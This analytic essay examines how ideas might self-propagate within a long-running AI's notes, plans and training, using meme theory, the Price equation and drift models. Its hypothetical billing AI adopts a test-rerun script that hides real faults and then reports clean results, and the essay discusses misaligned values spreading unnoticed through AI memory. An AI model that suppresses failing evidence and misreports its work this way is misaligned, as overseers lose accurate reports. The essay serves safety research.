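# Self-propagating ideas inside an AI's beliefs and plans

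## What would it mean for an idea to spread inside a single mind?

A self-propagating idea affects its holder in ways that make the holder more likely to use it, store it or pass it on again. Writers on culture have looked for such ideas in tunes, rumours, customs and religions, which spread from person to person. Ideas could also spread within a single AI that works for weeks or years on end, because it writes notes, settles on rules of thumb and sets itself sub-goals, then comes back to them later. The ideas it comes back to most often will shape much of what it believes and does. It may come back to them because they are true and useful, or simply because something about them makes them likely to recur.

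We will call an AI of this kind a "long-running reasoner". Its "stock of ideas" is everything it keeps and may use again, including beliefs, rules of thumb, stored skills, and sub-goals. The value of an idea is how much holding it improves the reasoner's accuracy or serves the goals the reasoner is meant to serve. The worry is that an idea could become common in the stock for reasons that have little to do with its value.

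### Memes and replicators

The vocabulary comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, argued that evolution does not depend on DNA in particular. It depends on replicators, which the physicist David Deutsch, in Taking Children Seriously's *The Evolution of Culture* (2023), defines as entities that can cause themselves to be copied. Genes are one sort. Dawkins proposed that human culture had produced another and named it the meme: a tune, a catch-phrase, a way of making pots, anything that passes from brain to brain by imitation. (The captioned pictures that now go by the name are a later and much narrower use.)

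Dawkins listed three qualities that make a replicator successful: its copies are long-lasting, numerous, and accurate. He thought the number of copies mattered far more than how long any one of them lasted, and he admitted that his case was weak on accuracy, since people alter nearly everything they repeat. He insisted that a meme succeeds by spreading in the pool of memes, whether or not it helps the person who carries it or that person's genes. His theory doesn't require memes to want anything. He called them "selfish" as shorthand for the fact that the memes people end up seeing around them are the ones whose effects happen to get them copied.

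Deutsch cautions that genes and memes fall under the same theory but differ in their mechanisms and outcomes, and that an argument by analogy justifies nothing without an independent reason why the analogy should hold. Anyone who reasons from genes to culture and then from culture to the inside of one AI needs such a reason for each step.

### From many minds to one

Dawkins pointed out that a brain can do only one or a few things at once, so a meme that holds a person's attention keeps it from other memes. He compared this with the computer centres of the time, which rationed hours and storage among their users. But for memes to evolve, they must multiply as well as compete. Multiplication is easy to measure in a crowd, because one can count the people who know a tune, but it is much less clear what to count inside one person.

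In his talk *Intracranial memetics*, Tim Tyler gave that name to the study of what happens to ideas inside a single mind. Memetics usually treats the brain as a black box and follows ideas between brains, such as how a religion reaches people through holy books, missionaries and marriages. Intracranial memetics treats the outside world as the black box and follows an idea after it has arrived. For example, whether a Christian who is thinking of marrying a Muslim will convert depends on how one set of ideas fares against those already in that person's mind. Tyler thought it obvious that ideas vary within a mind and compete for limited mental resources, but he was much less certain that they reproduce there.

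At this point he played a clip of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that rehearsing an idea is already a way of copying it. Dennett made a similar point in an essay on the evolution of music, describing the hymn tunes that Bach reworked as memes that had been "replicating for years" in the brains of people who hummed them. A blog post, *Within-brain evolution and cultural epidemiology* (2013), describes how this might happen: each time a person hums a catchy song, the brain lays down more memory traces, all very similar, and the tune gets harder to forget.

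Tyler found the literal version hard to believe. When a phrase is repeated a hundred times, the brain more likely stores it once and keeps some tally of the repetitions than stores a hundred copies, much as a programmer replaces a repeated block of code with one function and calls it from many places. Brain science has not removed this obvious doubt about the whole notion. Some theorists hold that one group of neurons can copy a pattern to another. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* describes several such schemes, which it calls the neuronal replicator hypothesis. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* models one in which a layer of neurons passes its wiring on to the next layer, roughly as a strand of DNA serves as a template. Yet *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, which favors the hypothesis, acknowledged that no experiment had verified it.

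The linguist Luke McCrohon goes further than Tyler. In *The Two-Stage Life Cycle of Cultural Replicators* (2012), he argues that an idea in a brain cannot copy itself at all. It can only lead its holder to produce something outside the brain, such as speech or writing, from which a brain then learns the idea afresh. But the paper also offers some support for the view that an idea can spread inside one mind. An unused memory becomes harder to recall, and using it or meeting its outward form again halts the fading and can reverse it. Using an idea therefore makes its later use more likely, even if the brain stores only one copy.

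That suggests a looser way of counting. In Tyler's example, a person plans to shop for a present for their mother, expects it to go well, and so plans to shop for one for their father. The second plan is largely a copy of the first, even if the brain stores the concepts "shop" and "present" only once. Similarly, an idea can multiply by being recalled more often, appearing in more plans, or having more beliefs depend on it.

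For an idea to spread inside a single mind, earlier uses have to cause later ones. Frequent use alone should not count. A clerk may look up the same tax rate forty times a day because forty customers ask, and none of those look-ups causes another. Suppose each use of an idea leads, on average, to *m* further uses that would not otherwise have happened. One use prompted from outside then results in 1 + *m* + *m*² + … uses in total, which equals 1/(1 − *m*) if *m* is below 1. If *m* is 0.5, the idea is used twice as often as the work calls for; if *m* is 0.9, ten times as often. If *m* is above 1, use grows until something limits it. An idea can therefore be heavily overused even when *m* is below 1. Measuring *m* is hard because it requires knowing what the reasoner would have done without the earlier use.

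Gabora (1997), in *The Origin and Evolution of Culture and Creativity*, pointed out that memes, unlike genes, contain no instructions for their own reproduction, and that brains copy them instead. She counted even a private thought, such as noticing a shorter route to work, as a meme. On her account, what spreads in a mind depends heavily on the machinery that recalls, combines and restates ideas. In an AI, engineers build much of that machinery.

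### A rule of thumb over one month

A long-running reasoner built around a language model works from its context, the limited stretch of text the model can read at once. The system also searches files of notes kept outside the context and reads them back in. It may keep skills, which are scripts or written procedures it can run again, and plans that carry over from one day to the next. The developer may also train a later version of the model on records of the work, so that habits that began as text end up in the model itself.

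Suppose a company puts such a reasoner in charge of its billing software. Automatic tests run every night, and on 2 March one fails. It passes when the reasoner reruns it, so the reasoner writes in its notes, "Failures in the invoice tests are usually timing glitches, so rerun before investigating." Over the following week there are four more failures. Each one brings the line back into the context, the rerun passes, and the reasoner adds a remark that the rule worked. By 10 March the notes have grown too long, so the reasoner condenses them and shortens the line to "rerun failed tests first", which no longer mentions invoices.

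On the 14th the reasoner writes a script that reruns any failed test up to three times and reports a failure only if all three reruns fail. On the 18th it plans the tests for a new refunds module and includes the script. The nightly reports look clean, so it concludes that the software works well and recommends an early release. On the 25th an administrator wipes the notes. Two days later a test that the script does not cover fails. The reasoner looks through its old logs, finds many reruns, and writes down the same rule again. At the end of the month the developer trains the next model on these records, and the new model reruns failed tests even without a note of the rule.

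The notes never contained more than one copy of the rule, which is how Tyler supposed a brain would store an idea. But by April the rule had re-entered the context at least four times and had shaped a script, a test plan, a belief about the software, a release recommendation and a trained habit. McCrohon's objection has little force here either. A line in a file is an outward form, and reading it back in is a kind of learning from it, so one reasoner can complete his whole cycle without a second mind. A program can even copy a sentence from a file into a plan word for word.

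Through the 25th, the reasoner was re-using the rule from a stored copy. On the 27th it had no stored copy to consult, and it re-derived the rule. Anthropologists have long disagreed about how much of human culture people copy and how much they rebuild in this way. Deleting a note stops the reasoner from re-using that note, but the reasoner can still re-derive the idea as long as the logs, or the model's own leanings, support the same conclusion.

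### Useful, lucky or self-propagating

The rule about reruns might have become common because it is good. If timing glitches cause most of the failures, a one-minute rerun usually saves an hour of searching, and a sensible engineer would rerun the test too.

It might also have been luck. If the first failure had been a real fault, the reasoner might have written "investigate every failure at once", and that rule might have worked about as well. Biologists call it drift when chance alone changes how common something is.

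Or the rule might have become established because of how it affects the reasoner that follows it. Suppose the refunds module has a real fault that makes a test fail half the time. After a first failure, the chance that all three reruns also fail is one in eight. So seven times out of eight, the script reports nothing, the record shows another harmless glitch, and the rule looks better supported than before. Here the rule is self-propagating because acting on it removes the evidence that would have counted against it.

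These histories can look identical from the outside, with the same line in the notes and the same number of uses, but changing the conditions can distinguish them. Removing a useful rule would make the work worse. If the month were run again with the failures in a different order, a lucky rule might lose its place to another. If the script also logged first failures, the self-propagating rule would lose the advantage it got from hiding them. Real cases will mix these histories, and a rule can easily start by luck, prove useful for a while, and then survive because of its side effects. Selection means that some ideas are kept or multiplied more than others. This applies to both the useful rule and the self-propagating one, so evidence of selection in an AI's notes would not by itself be evidence of trouble.

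Self-propagating ideas are not always bad. Dennett (1998), in *Memes*, sorted memes the way biologists sort organisms that live in or on others. Parasites harm the host, commensals make no difference to it, and mutualists help it, with no sharp line between them. Once the instruction "read your notes before starting work" is in an AI's notes, the AI rereads it every morning, and it is probably good advice. Dennett argued that we have to ask who benefits, and that the answer may be unwelcome. His example is an ant that keeps climbing a stalk of grass because a parasitic fluke in its brain drives it up there, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing helps the fluke, which breeds in the sheep's gut, but not the ant. He concluded that we shouldn't assume a cultural trait spread because its hosts saw some benefit in it.

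### Kokotajlo's ships

In a short post on an AI safety research forum, *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) applied this way of thinking to advanced AI. He compared memes to the crews of sailing ships. To predict where a ship will go, it helps most to know whether its crew are French or English, and whether they are merchants, pirates or soldiers. The size of the hold and the number of gun-ports are less useful, since a ship built for cargo may well be carrying troops. A ship's present crew depends mostly on dealings with earlier crews, such as fights and payments in port. Similarly, on the view Kokotajlo was describing, the best explanation of what people do is which memes they hold and how those memes fared against others.

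He contrasted this with the more usual picture of a highly capable agent with its own goals, and drew four implications, which he called vague. First, trained systems often pick up goals their developers didn't intend, and on the memetic view this would be normal. Second, such a system might have no stable goal, if its goal depends on the memes it currently holds and those can change in ways that are hard to predict. Third, training would be a different problem at each level of ability, and success at one level might not carry over to the next, because systems that can't host memes, systems that can host simple ones and systems that can host complex ones all behave differently. Fourth, the memes an AI meets in use would probably be very different from those it met in training, since people want it to learn new things for them.

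Donald Hobson made the sharpest objection in the comments, arguing that even if memes have a large effect on human behaviour, it does not follow that they will have one on AIs. Kokotajlo replied that he was only raising the possibility and asking what would follow from it, and he asked for reasons to think AIs would be less susceptible. The exchange did not settle whether memes will have a large effect on AIs, so the post's argument remains conditional. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that talk of memes presupposes a population for them to spread in. He added that an AI built to simulate physics would be a poor home for most human memes, while a future language model might be a very good one. One answer to Filan is that a single reasoner can contain such a population in a month of notes, plans and scripts, but this does not address Hobson's objection.

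Another objection in the comments under *What if memes are common in highly capable minds* was that memes should not count as the cause of what people do, because capable minds contain predictive models of the world, themselves and others, and memes contain none. This objection seems weaker, since Dennett's fluke presumably has no model of the ant or the sheep but still causes the ant to climb.

Hobson's objection gets some unexpected support from a 2013 talk by Dennett, transcribed as *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*. Dennett argued that the brain runs on real competition among its parts with nobody in overall charge, whereas ordinary software is like a planned economy, in which no subroutine has to compete for processor time. If that competition is what makes people good hosts for memes, a machine without it might be a bad host. A reader of the transcript replied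 that programmers could write the same competition into software. Similar competition may also arise without being programmed when a language model with limited context draws on a large store of notes, since each note it reads takes up room that another could have used. How susceptible such a system is then depends on how it chooses what to read and keep, and comparing it with people can't settle that in advance.

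The answer matters most for an AI that people trust to hold the same values for a very long time. Such an AI may start with the goals its makers intended, but it acts through sub-goals, rules and interpretations of those goals. If re-use slowly changes the mix of these, the AI's behaviour can change a lot without the AI, a developer or an attacker intending it. A short trial could easily miss this. If one interpretation of an instruction gains 1 per cent a day on its rival, an even split becomes about 1.35 to 1 after a month, which a tester would hardly notice, and about 38 to 1 after a year. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* similarly argues that, for AIs with long-term memory, nobody can simulate a memory bank with a long enough history, or the cumulative selection on what stays in it. It also observes that dozens or hundreds of researchers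 study whether training could produce an AI that secretly works against its developers, while the spread of bad values after training has had far less attention.

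## When does being used often come apart from being useful?

An interpretation that gains 1 per cent a day on its rival does harm only if it is the worse of the two. To know whether a stock of ideas is getting better or worse, we have to track how much each idea is worth and how much further use it leads to. George Price found a simple equation that combines the two. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) derives it for genes, but Price meant it to cover selection of any kind. He imagined a course on which a student's chance of passing depends on IQ. The average IQ of the students who pass will differ from the average of those who started, even if nobody's IQ has changed, and the equation gives the size of the difference. If the course also changes people's IQs, the equation needs a second term.

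### The Price equation

Take a stock of ideas at the start of a round, which might be a day's or a week's work. Call an idea's value *v*, and call the number of uses or copies it leaves in the next round *w*. An idea may also gain or lose value when the reasoner restates it, and Δ*v* is the amount. Writing E for an average over the stock, we get

change in mean *v* = Cov(*w*, *v*) / mean *w* + E(*w* × Δ*v*) / mean *w*

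The first term measures selection. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *v*), is positive if more valuable ideas tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no tendency either way. The second term measures how much ideas change in value, on average, as the reasoner passes them on. In this average, an idea that leaves three copies counts three times as much as an idea that leaves one. When the billing reasoner shortened its note about invoice tests to "rerun failed tests first", the rule became less accurate without pushing out any rival, so that loss belongs in the second term. Dividing by mean *w* only corrects for growth or shrinkage of the whole stock.

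The proof is short. Each idea counts in the next round in proportion to the copies it leaves, so the new mean is E(*w* × (*v* + Δ*v*)) / mean *w*. Subtracting the old mean gives the equation, because Cov(*w*, *v*) is by definition E(*w* × *v*) minus mean *w* × mean *v*. The proof assumes nothing about genes or brains. The equation can't be used to make predictions, because it only restates a change that has already happened. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) reports that critics have compared it to the footballer who, asked how the team will win its next match, answers "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child still learning the game needs exactly that answer. The equation defines selection, and so determines what we have to measure.

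If Cov(*w*, *v*) is zero, how often ideas recur has no overall connection with their value, and selection leaves their average value unchanged. The reasoner misses the improvement it would have got from favouring its better ideas, and one idea may still crowd out the rest. Selection lowers the average only if the covariance is negative, which means that something about the worse ideas makes them recur more. They might be vaguer, for instance, and so match more searches. Even when the covariance is positive, a very bad idea can still come up every day.

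Suppose half the ideas in a stock have value 0.8 and leave 1.0 copies each per round. The other half have value 0.4 but are catchier and leave 1.5. The mean value is 0.60 and the mean number of copies is 1.25. The average of copies times value (*w* × *v*) is (0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5) / 2 = 0.70, so the covariance is 0.70 − 1.25 × 0.60 = −0.05. Dividing by 1.25 gives the change in mean value, −0.04, so the mean falls from 0.60 to 0.56 in one round. Every round multiplies the ratio of worse ideas to better ones by 1.5. After ten rounds the ratio is about 58 to 1, the worse ideas make up about 98 per cent of the stock, and the mean is about 0.41, even though no individual idea has lost any value.

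If the reasoner also checks and corrects each idea when passing it on, raising its value by 0.05, the second term becomes +0.05. This is larger than the first round's loss of 0.04, so the mean rises to 0.61. Later losses are smaller (0.037 in the second round), so the mean keeps rising as long as each correction still adds 0.05.

But the check doesn't change how fast each kind multiplies, and the worse kind still reaches 98 per cent after ten rounds. If the check ran out of things to correct after three rounds, the mean would peak at about 0.64 and then fall towards 0.55, below where it started. A check that corrected only the better kind would add 0.02 in the first round, and one that corrected only the worse kind would add 0.03, neither of which would be enough to make up for the loss.

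### One trend, several possible causes

A reasoner may therefore still be favouring its worse ideas even when its ideas are improving on average. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, illustrates the general problem with songs. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. Predictable songs are easier to remember and sing.

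In one simulation, singers with predictable songs attracted more learners. In another, learners picked their teachers at random but tended to remember a song as slightly simpler than it was. In the third, elaborate songs attracted more learners because they brought prestige, but the learners forgot so much of the detail that songs became simpler anyway. Average unpredictability fell in almost the same way in all three, so someone who saw only that trend couldn't tell whether selection had caused it, played no part, or worked against it.

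Researchers can measure the two terms, selection and transmission, separately, at least in people. Nettle describes an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas on disgusting stories. They measured selection by which stories participants chose to read, and transmission by comparing the story each participant received with the version that participant then produced. Both terms favoured disgust. Researchers could study an AI in a similar way by logging which notes it opens and comparing each note with the version it writes back. This is a proposal, but most of the data would be easy to collect.

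Nettle also doubts that anyone can count *w* for most of human culture. When two people argue about a theory, each keeps changing the other's mind, so neither is simply the ancestor. Counting performances of a song instead of singers avoids this circularity, since a later performance can't influence an earlier one. But if each performance draws a little on hundreds of others, the number of "offspring" means very little. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, likewise finds that the way culture reproduces is a problem for highly formal accounts. By contrast, *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory* defends the equation as a suitable way to formalise cultural evolution, while granting that it has no definite empirical content.

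Counting is easier in an AI in one respect, because the software can log every note the model reads. But a plan that the reasoner writes with thirty notes in its context has thirty possible parents. Some uses have no parent, as when the clerk looks up a tax rate because a customer asks. The simple form of the equation doesn't account for these uses, so an investigator would have to count them separately.

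Measuring *v* can also go wrong if the measure of value includes use. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared ways for AI agents to keep lessons from past tasks. One system scored each stored skill by multiplying its success rate by the logarithm of one plus the number of times the skill had appeared in a prompt. With natural logarithms, a skill that was present for 3 successes in 4 tasks scores about 1.2, and a skill that was present for 20 successes in 40 tasks scores about 1.9. The logarithm sensibly keeps the system from trusting a skill after only one or two trials, but it also lets a mediocre skill outrank a better one just because it has been used more. Since the system regularly deleted its lowest-scoring skills, heavy use also helped protect a skill from deletion.

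### Common by chance

Three rules could come to account for most of what a reasoner does by chance, rather than because of anything good or bad about them. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) shows how this can happen, using a random-copying model. Each member of a population holds one variant, such as a first name or a pottery motif. At every step, new individuals replace the old ones. Most copy the variant of someone picked at random from the step before, and a small fraction invent a new one. No variant is better or more attractive than any other.

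When the model ran with 250 individuals for 1,000 steps, most variants appeared rarely, and a very few appeared thousands of times more often than most of the rest. A variant with ten holders is ten times as likely to be copied next as a variant with one, so a variant that happens to be copied early is more likely to be copied again. Most new variants die out, and nobody can predict which few will become very popular.

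Bentley and colleagues found similarly lopsided counts in American first names, pottery decorations from Neolithic villages in Germany, and US patent citations. The patent counts fitted the simulation less well. They fell off too steeply, perhaps because patent rules require applicants to cite relevant earlier work.

The same thing could happen in a reasoner's notes. Suppose a reasoner has twenty equally good rules and makes twenty uses of them a day, each copying a random use from the previous day. If no new rules are added, one rule will eventually account for every use. This takes about forty days on average, and each rule has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that remains. A steady rise in a rule's use is no better evidence that the rule is useful than a high count is. *Words as alleles* shows that a model of language learners with no selection among word forms can produce the S-shaped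 curve (slow, then fast, then slow) by which new forms take over a language.

Even when the model fits, chance may not be the explanation. Bentley and colleagues warn that selection can leave much the same pattern if conditions keep changing which variant it favours. Kandler and Shennan (2013) later found that random copying did not adequately describe how the popularity of pottery decorations changed over time in early Neolithic Central Europe. The model probably works best as a baseline. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that it accounted for the overall spread of popularity among American dog breeds over 50 years, but that certain breeds had shifted far more than it would predict and so need further explanation.

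An investigator could apply the model to an AI in the same way, by recording how many uses its rules get and how often new rules appear, then simulating random copying at those rates. The investigator would then look for rules that rose faster than random copying produces in the simulation. A more direct test is to repeat the month with the events in a different order. If twenty rules were equally good and equally catchy, the chance of the same rule winning the first run and two repeats would be 1 in 400.

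Repeated runs would also improve the estimate of selection, because luck alone will usually make the covariance between use and value nonzero in any one month. Gardner shows that we can remove luck from the selection term by replacing the number of copies an idea happened to leave with the average number it would leave over all possible outcomes. Both procedures are proposals. They could rule out chance, but a rule that spread most in every run, as the rule about reruns might, could still be useless.

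### Separating the useful from the self-propagating

The Price equation can't by itself separate an idea's usefulness from its self-propagation, because that requires knowing what the idea causes. Frank (2026) stresses in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that splitting a change into two terms only describes the change. The split becomes a causal claim only if we add assumptions about what would have happened if one factor had changed and the others had stayed the same. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises one recent causal reading of the equation for ignoring hidden common causes, which can make two things correlate when neither affects the other.

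The difficulty of a task can affect both whether an AI uses an idea and whether it succeeds. Suppose a debugging rule raises the success rate on hard tasks from 40 to 50 per cent, and the AI looks it up only when a task is hard. Easy tasks succeed 80 per cent of the time without it. The log will then show 50 per cent success with the rule and 80 per cent without, so a helpful rule will look harmful. Wang and colleagues compared tasks in which their agents had retrieved a given lesson with tasks in which they had not, and for this reason they do not interpret the difference as causal.

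The remedy is for the system to toss a coin whenever the reasoner is about to read the rule, and to leave the rule out on tails. The investigator then compares the results with and without it. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills, one correct and one with a wrong procedure, for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then tried the tasks. It succeeded on 40 per cent with the correct skills, 23 per cent with no skills and 20 per cent with the wrong ones.

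The gain from correct skills looks substantial, though 30 tasks is a small sample. The gap between 23 and 20 per cent is about one task, so the wrong skills may have done no harm. More importantly, the skills were new to the agent, so although the experiment shows that withholding an idea can reveal that it is useful, it doesn't test the ideas an agent has come to rely on by itself.

In another of their experiments, agents drew lessons from their own work and wrote themselves guidance for the task at hand, then either stored it for later tasks or threw it away. Throwing it away gave better results in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time without storage and 26.7 per cent with it, while Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time without storage and 92.7 per cent with it. These comparisons tested all the lessons together.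 An experiment that withholds a single well-established idea from the agent that established it has so far only been proposed.

Whoever runs that test will need a measure of success that the idea can't distort. Hiding the rerun script would make the billing reasoner's work look worse in its nightly reports, because more failures would show up, but it might reduce the number of faults that customers later run into. The system would also have to hide the idea everywhere, since a script or a trained habit can keep having the same effect after the note is gone. Finding that the idea brings no benefit wouldn't explain how it became common, because an idea can be useless whether it spread by luck or by propagating itself.

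**Starting from the raw evidence.** A second proposal is to see whether a fresh instance reaches the same idea from the logs and test results, without any of the notes, rules or summaries. A fresh instance is a new running copy of the model with nothing in its context from the earlier work. It would be better to use twenty instances and also show ten of them the note that states the idea. If nine of those ten adopted the idea and only two of the other ten did, most of the idea's support would come from the note.

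If nearly all the fresh instances adopted the rule with or without the note, the rule could still be false. Instances of one model may share a bias, and the rule may have affected the logs they read. The billing reasoner's logs, for example, were full of reruns that the rule had caused. The investigator would need evidence from before the rule existed, or from a period when the reasoner traced every failure to its source. If the fresh instances don't reach the rule, the original reasoner's notes may have misled it, or it may have learned something during the month that isn't in the logs.

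**Tracing descent.** To find out which ideas come from which, Wang and colleagues recorded the stored lessons in an agent's context during each task and counted them as the parents of any new lesson the agent drew from that task. Records like these give an estimate of *w*, but they show only that an idea was present, not that it had any influence. An idea that the system loads into every context would count as a parent of every new lesson. Someone also has to decide when a reworded rule is still the same rule.

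Combining this with withholding, which is also a proposal, would give the most direct test of self-propagation, because it would show how one use of an idea affects later use. Because an AI's files and context can be saved and restarted, an investigator could start many runs from the same saved state, hide the rule on a single occasion in half of them, and count how often the rule or its descendants appeared over the following weeks. If each hidden use led to *D* fewer later uses on average, then *m*, the average number of further uses that each use directly causes, would be *D* / (1 + *D*), provided *m* is below 1 and the runs are long enough.

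The same runs would show whether the work got better or worse. If a rule increases its own use and also improves the results, the reasoner may be keeping it because it works. If the results stay flat or decline, usefulness can't explain the increase. The comparison would still miss any habit that training had already built into the model, because that habit would be present in every run, whether or not the rule was hidden.

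## Why do useless or harmful beliefs spread in human cultures, and which of the causes need more than one mind?

Anthropologists and historians have studied many beliefs that became common without benefiting the people who held them. Their explanations apply to a long-running reasoner only if the same causes could operate in a single mind. Some can't, because they depend on one person copying another.

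### Copying is cheaper than checking

The best-known account comes from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson. They developed it mathematically in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) and presented it to a wider audience in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005). Their account starts with the benefits of copying. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, they ask readers to imagine trying to build a kayak on an Arctic beach from driftwood and sealskins. Almost everyone would fail, because a good kayak depends on many details, from the shape of the frame to the time of year when the hunter takes the skins. No Arctic hunter worked all this out alone. Each generation copied the last and occasionally made a small improvement.

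A learner in such a tradition can't be very selective. A young Aleut can try one or two changes to a kayak and compare the few boats he sees, but that is far too little evidence to find the best design. Boyd and Richerson argue that when it is hard to tell which option is best, natural selection favours people who rely heavily on imitation and put little trust in their own experience. Such people still have some crude checks. For example, they can avoid many poisons by rejecting bitter foods, but some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter foods, such as acorns, are safe after cooking. A more accurate check would take more effort. People who take in a tradition with little effort will therefore take in some harmful beliefs with it, and Boyd and Richerson think no change to human psychology could prevent this entirely without losing the benefits too.

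People follow some rules about whom and what to copy. Irons, in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, a critique of the theory, lists several, including imitating people of high status, the most common behaviour, and whatever seems to work best. People who copy the successful don't have to find out what made them successful, but they copy irrelevant things as well. The blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes an experiment from *Not by Genes Alone* in which people who had heard an expert's opinion on student activism tended to voice a similar opinion. They did so just as readily when the expert specialised in the Ming dynasty.

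Because people copy others besides their parents, culture can also spread habits that genes could not. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, point out that people without children can still pass on their culture. *Not by Genes Alone* uses this to explain part of the fall in birth rates in rich countries. People who delay having children to study and advance their careers are more likely to get high-status jobs, and others then copy the values of people in those jobs. The book's main supporting case is the Amish and the Hutterites, who are fairly wealthy but have large families, and whose customs limit this kind of copying. They also differ from their neighbours in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that such copying lowers birth rates.

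Having fewer children also doesn't necessarily make someone worse off. A professional who prefers a career to a large family may be getting what they want. In *Parasites of the mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) therefore reserve the term "mental parasite" for beliefs that work against the interests of the people who hold them, rather than applying it to every habit that reduces biological fitness. Their standard is closer to the one that matters for an AI's ideas.

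### Remedies that fail stay in use

Useless ideas can spread even if nobody cares about prestige. Suppose one remedy cures an illness in two days, while another does nothing and the illness lasts ten. Patients use their remedy until they recover, and bring in an average of 0.3 new users for each day they use it. Each patient on the cure then brings in 0.6 new users, so the cure slowly disappears, while each patient on the useless remedy brings in 3, so it spreads fast. Patients may lose faith in a remedy that isn't working, but if they give up after four days on average, each still brings in 1.2 new users. They would have to give up within two days on average to cancel the useless remedy's advantage.

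Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, built a mathematical model of this process. In its simplest version people fall ill once and display the remedy only while they are ill. The average number of people who take up the remedy directly from one user is

*w* = *a*₁ / (*μ* + *ν* + *h* + *σ* + *τ*)

Here *a*₁ is the rate at which a sick user wins converts. The denominator adds up the rates at which sick users stop displaying the remedy. They may die of the disease (*ν*) or of something else (*μ*), give the remedy up (*h*), or recover. Recovery happens at a natural rate *σ* plus whatever the remedy contributes, *τ*, which is zero for a useless remedy and negative for a harmful one. The model also assumes that people are slower to abandon a remedy when they are recovering faster:

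*h* = *ρ*e^(−*a*(*σ* + *τ*))

In this formula, *ρ* is the rate at which people abandon a remedy that completely prevents recovery, and *a* determines how quickly the abandonment rate falls as recovery speeds up. Improving a remedy therefore has two opposite effects on its spread, because patients are less likely to abandon it but need it for less time.

With the paper's default values, an untreated illness lasts two months and a sick user wins converts at a rate of 12 a year. The equation gives 1.50 converts for a useless remedy and 0.99 for one that doubles the rate of recovery, so the useless remedy spreads and the effective one slowly dies out. A remedy that completely prevents recovery gets only 0.30 converts, because patients drop it after about nine days.

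These results depend heavily on how patient people are. Tanaka and colleagues chose the default *ρ* so that a useless remedy would win the most converts. Their equations imply that converts peak when the overall recovery rate, *σ* + *τ*, equals ln(*aρ*)/*a*. At the default values this is six a year, so a remedy spreads best if the illness lasts two months with treatment, however long it would last without it. The best-spreading remedy therefore halves an illness that would naturally last four months, but doubles the length of one that would naturally last one month. When people give up sooner, the remedy that spreads best is a more effective one.

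How far a remedy spreads also depends on whether people keep recommending it after they recover, and whether the illness comes back. The table shows the average number of direct converts per user, calculated from the paper's equations. In the second row, recovered people win converts at a tenth of the rate of ill people. In the third, recovered people fall ill again after six months on average.

| Conditions | Remedy prevents recovery | Remedy is useless | Remedy doubles recovery rate |
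|---|---|---|---|
| One illness, displayed only when ill | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| One illness, displayed when well too | 0.30 | 1.9 | 11.3 |
| Recurring illness, displayed only when ill | 0.30 | 2.4 | 15.4 |

The good remedy now spreads much faster than the useless one because its users stick with it for years, though the useless one still spreads. But if the good remedy also stopped the illness from ever returning, its users would stop displaying it, and its figure would fall back to 0.99 while the useless remedy's stayed at 2.4. Tanaka and colleagues likewise conclude that remedies that prevent relapse should spread less readily than those that don't.

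The model assumes that people copy remedies in proportion to how often they see them used, whether or not the remedies worked. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption by listing what an onlooker would have to know to judge a remedy, including whether the other patient had the same illness and whether that patient would have recovered anyway. If onlookers could judge this well, only effective remedies would spread. The effect also disappears if desperate patients are equally likely to try any remedy they have heard of, because a remedy then gains no extra users from being on display for longer.

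Tanaka and colleagues cite the burning of lame horses' legs as evidence that useless remedies persist. Owners have done this for millennia and still do, although trials have found that it doesn't work. But other explanations also predict that useless remedies would persist. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* proposes that patients who happen to improve are more likely to tell others about it. A better test of Tanaka and colleagues' model would be whether useless remedies are more common for illnesses that people get once than for illnesses that recur.

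A remedy that slows recovery gets more use because it keeps patients ill for longer, even if every patient would rather be cured. Tanaka and colleagues reject selfish memes as an explanation for bad medicine because they think people would have to prefer treatments that don't work, but a self-propagating idea doesn't require that preference.

### A persecution that served nobody

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for serving the Devil as witches. Most historians have given up theories that the killings benefited the clergy, the rich, men, or officials who wanted the victims' property, though many scholars have assumed that somebody must have gained. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, explain why. The property of executed witches rarely went to their persecutors, and trials were expensive. About a quarter of the victims were men, and members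 of the elite often accused one another. The surviving documents show people who were truly frightened of witches.

Hofhuis and Boudry propose that the beliefs behind witch hunts evolved without a designer. Ideas about witches varied from place to place. Some happened to cause bigger hunts, which attracted more attention and so spread those ideas to other towns. One such idea was the sabbat, a secret night-time gathering of witches, which gave interrogators a reason to demand the names of everyone who had been there. If witches could fly, the people named might live far away. Because witchcraft counted as an exceptional crime, courts could set aside the normal limits on torture, and the torture produced both confessions and names.

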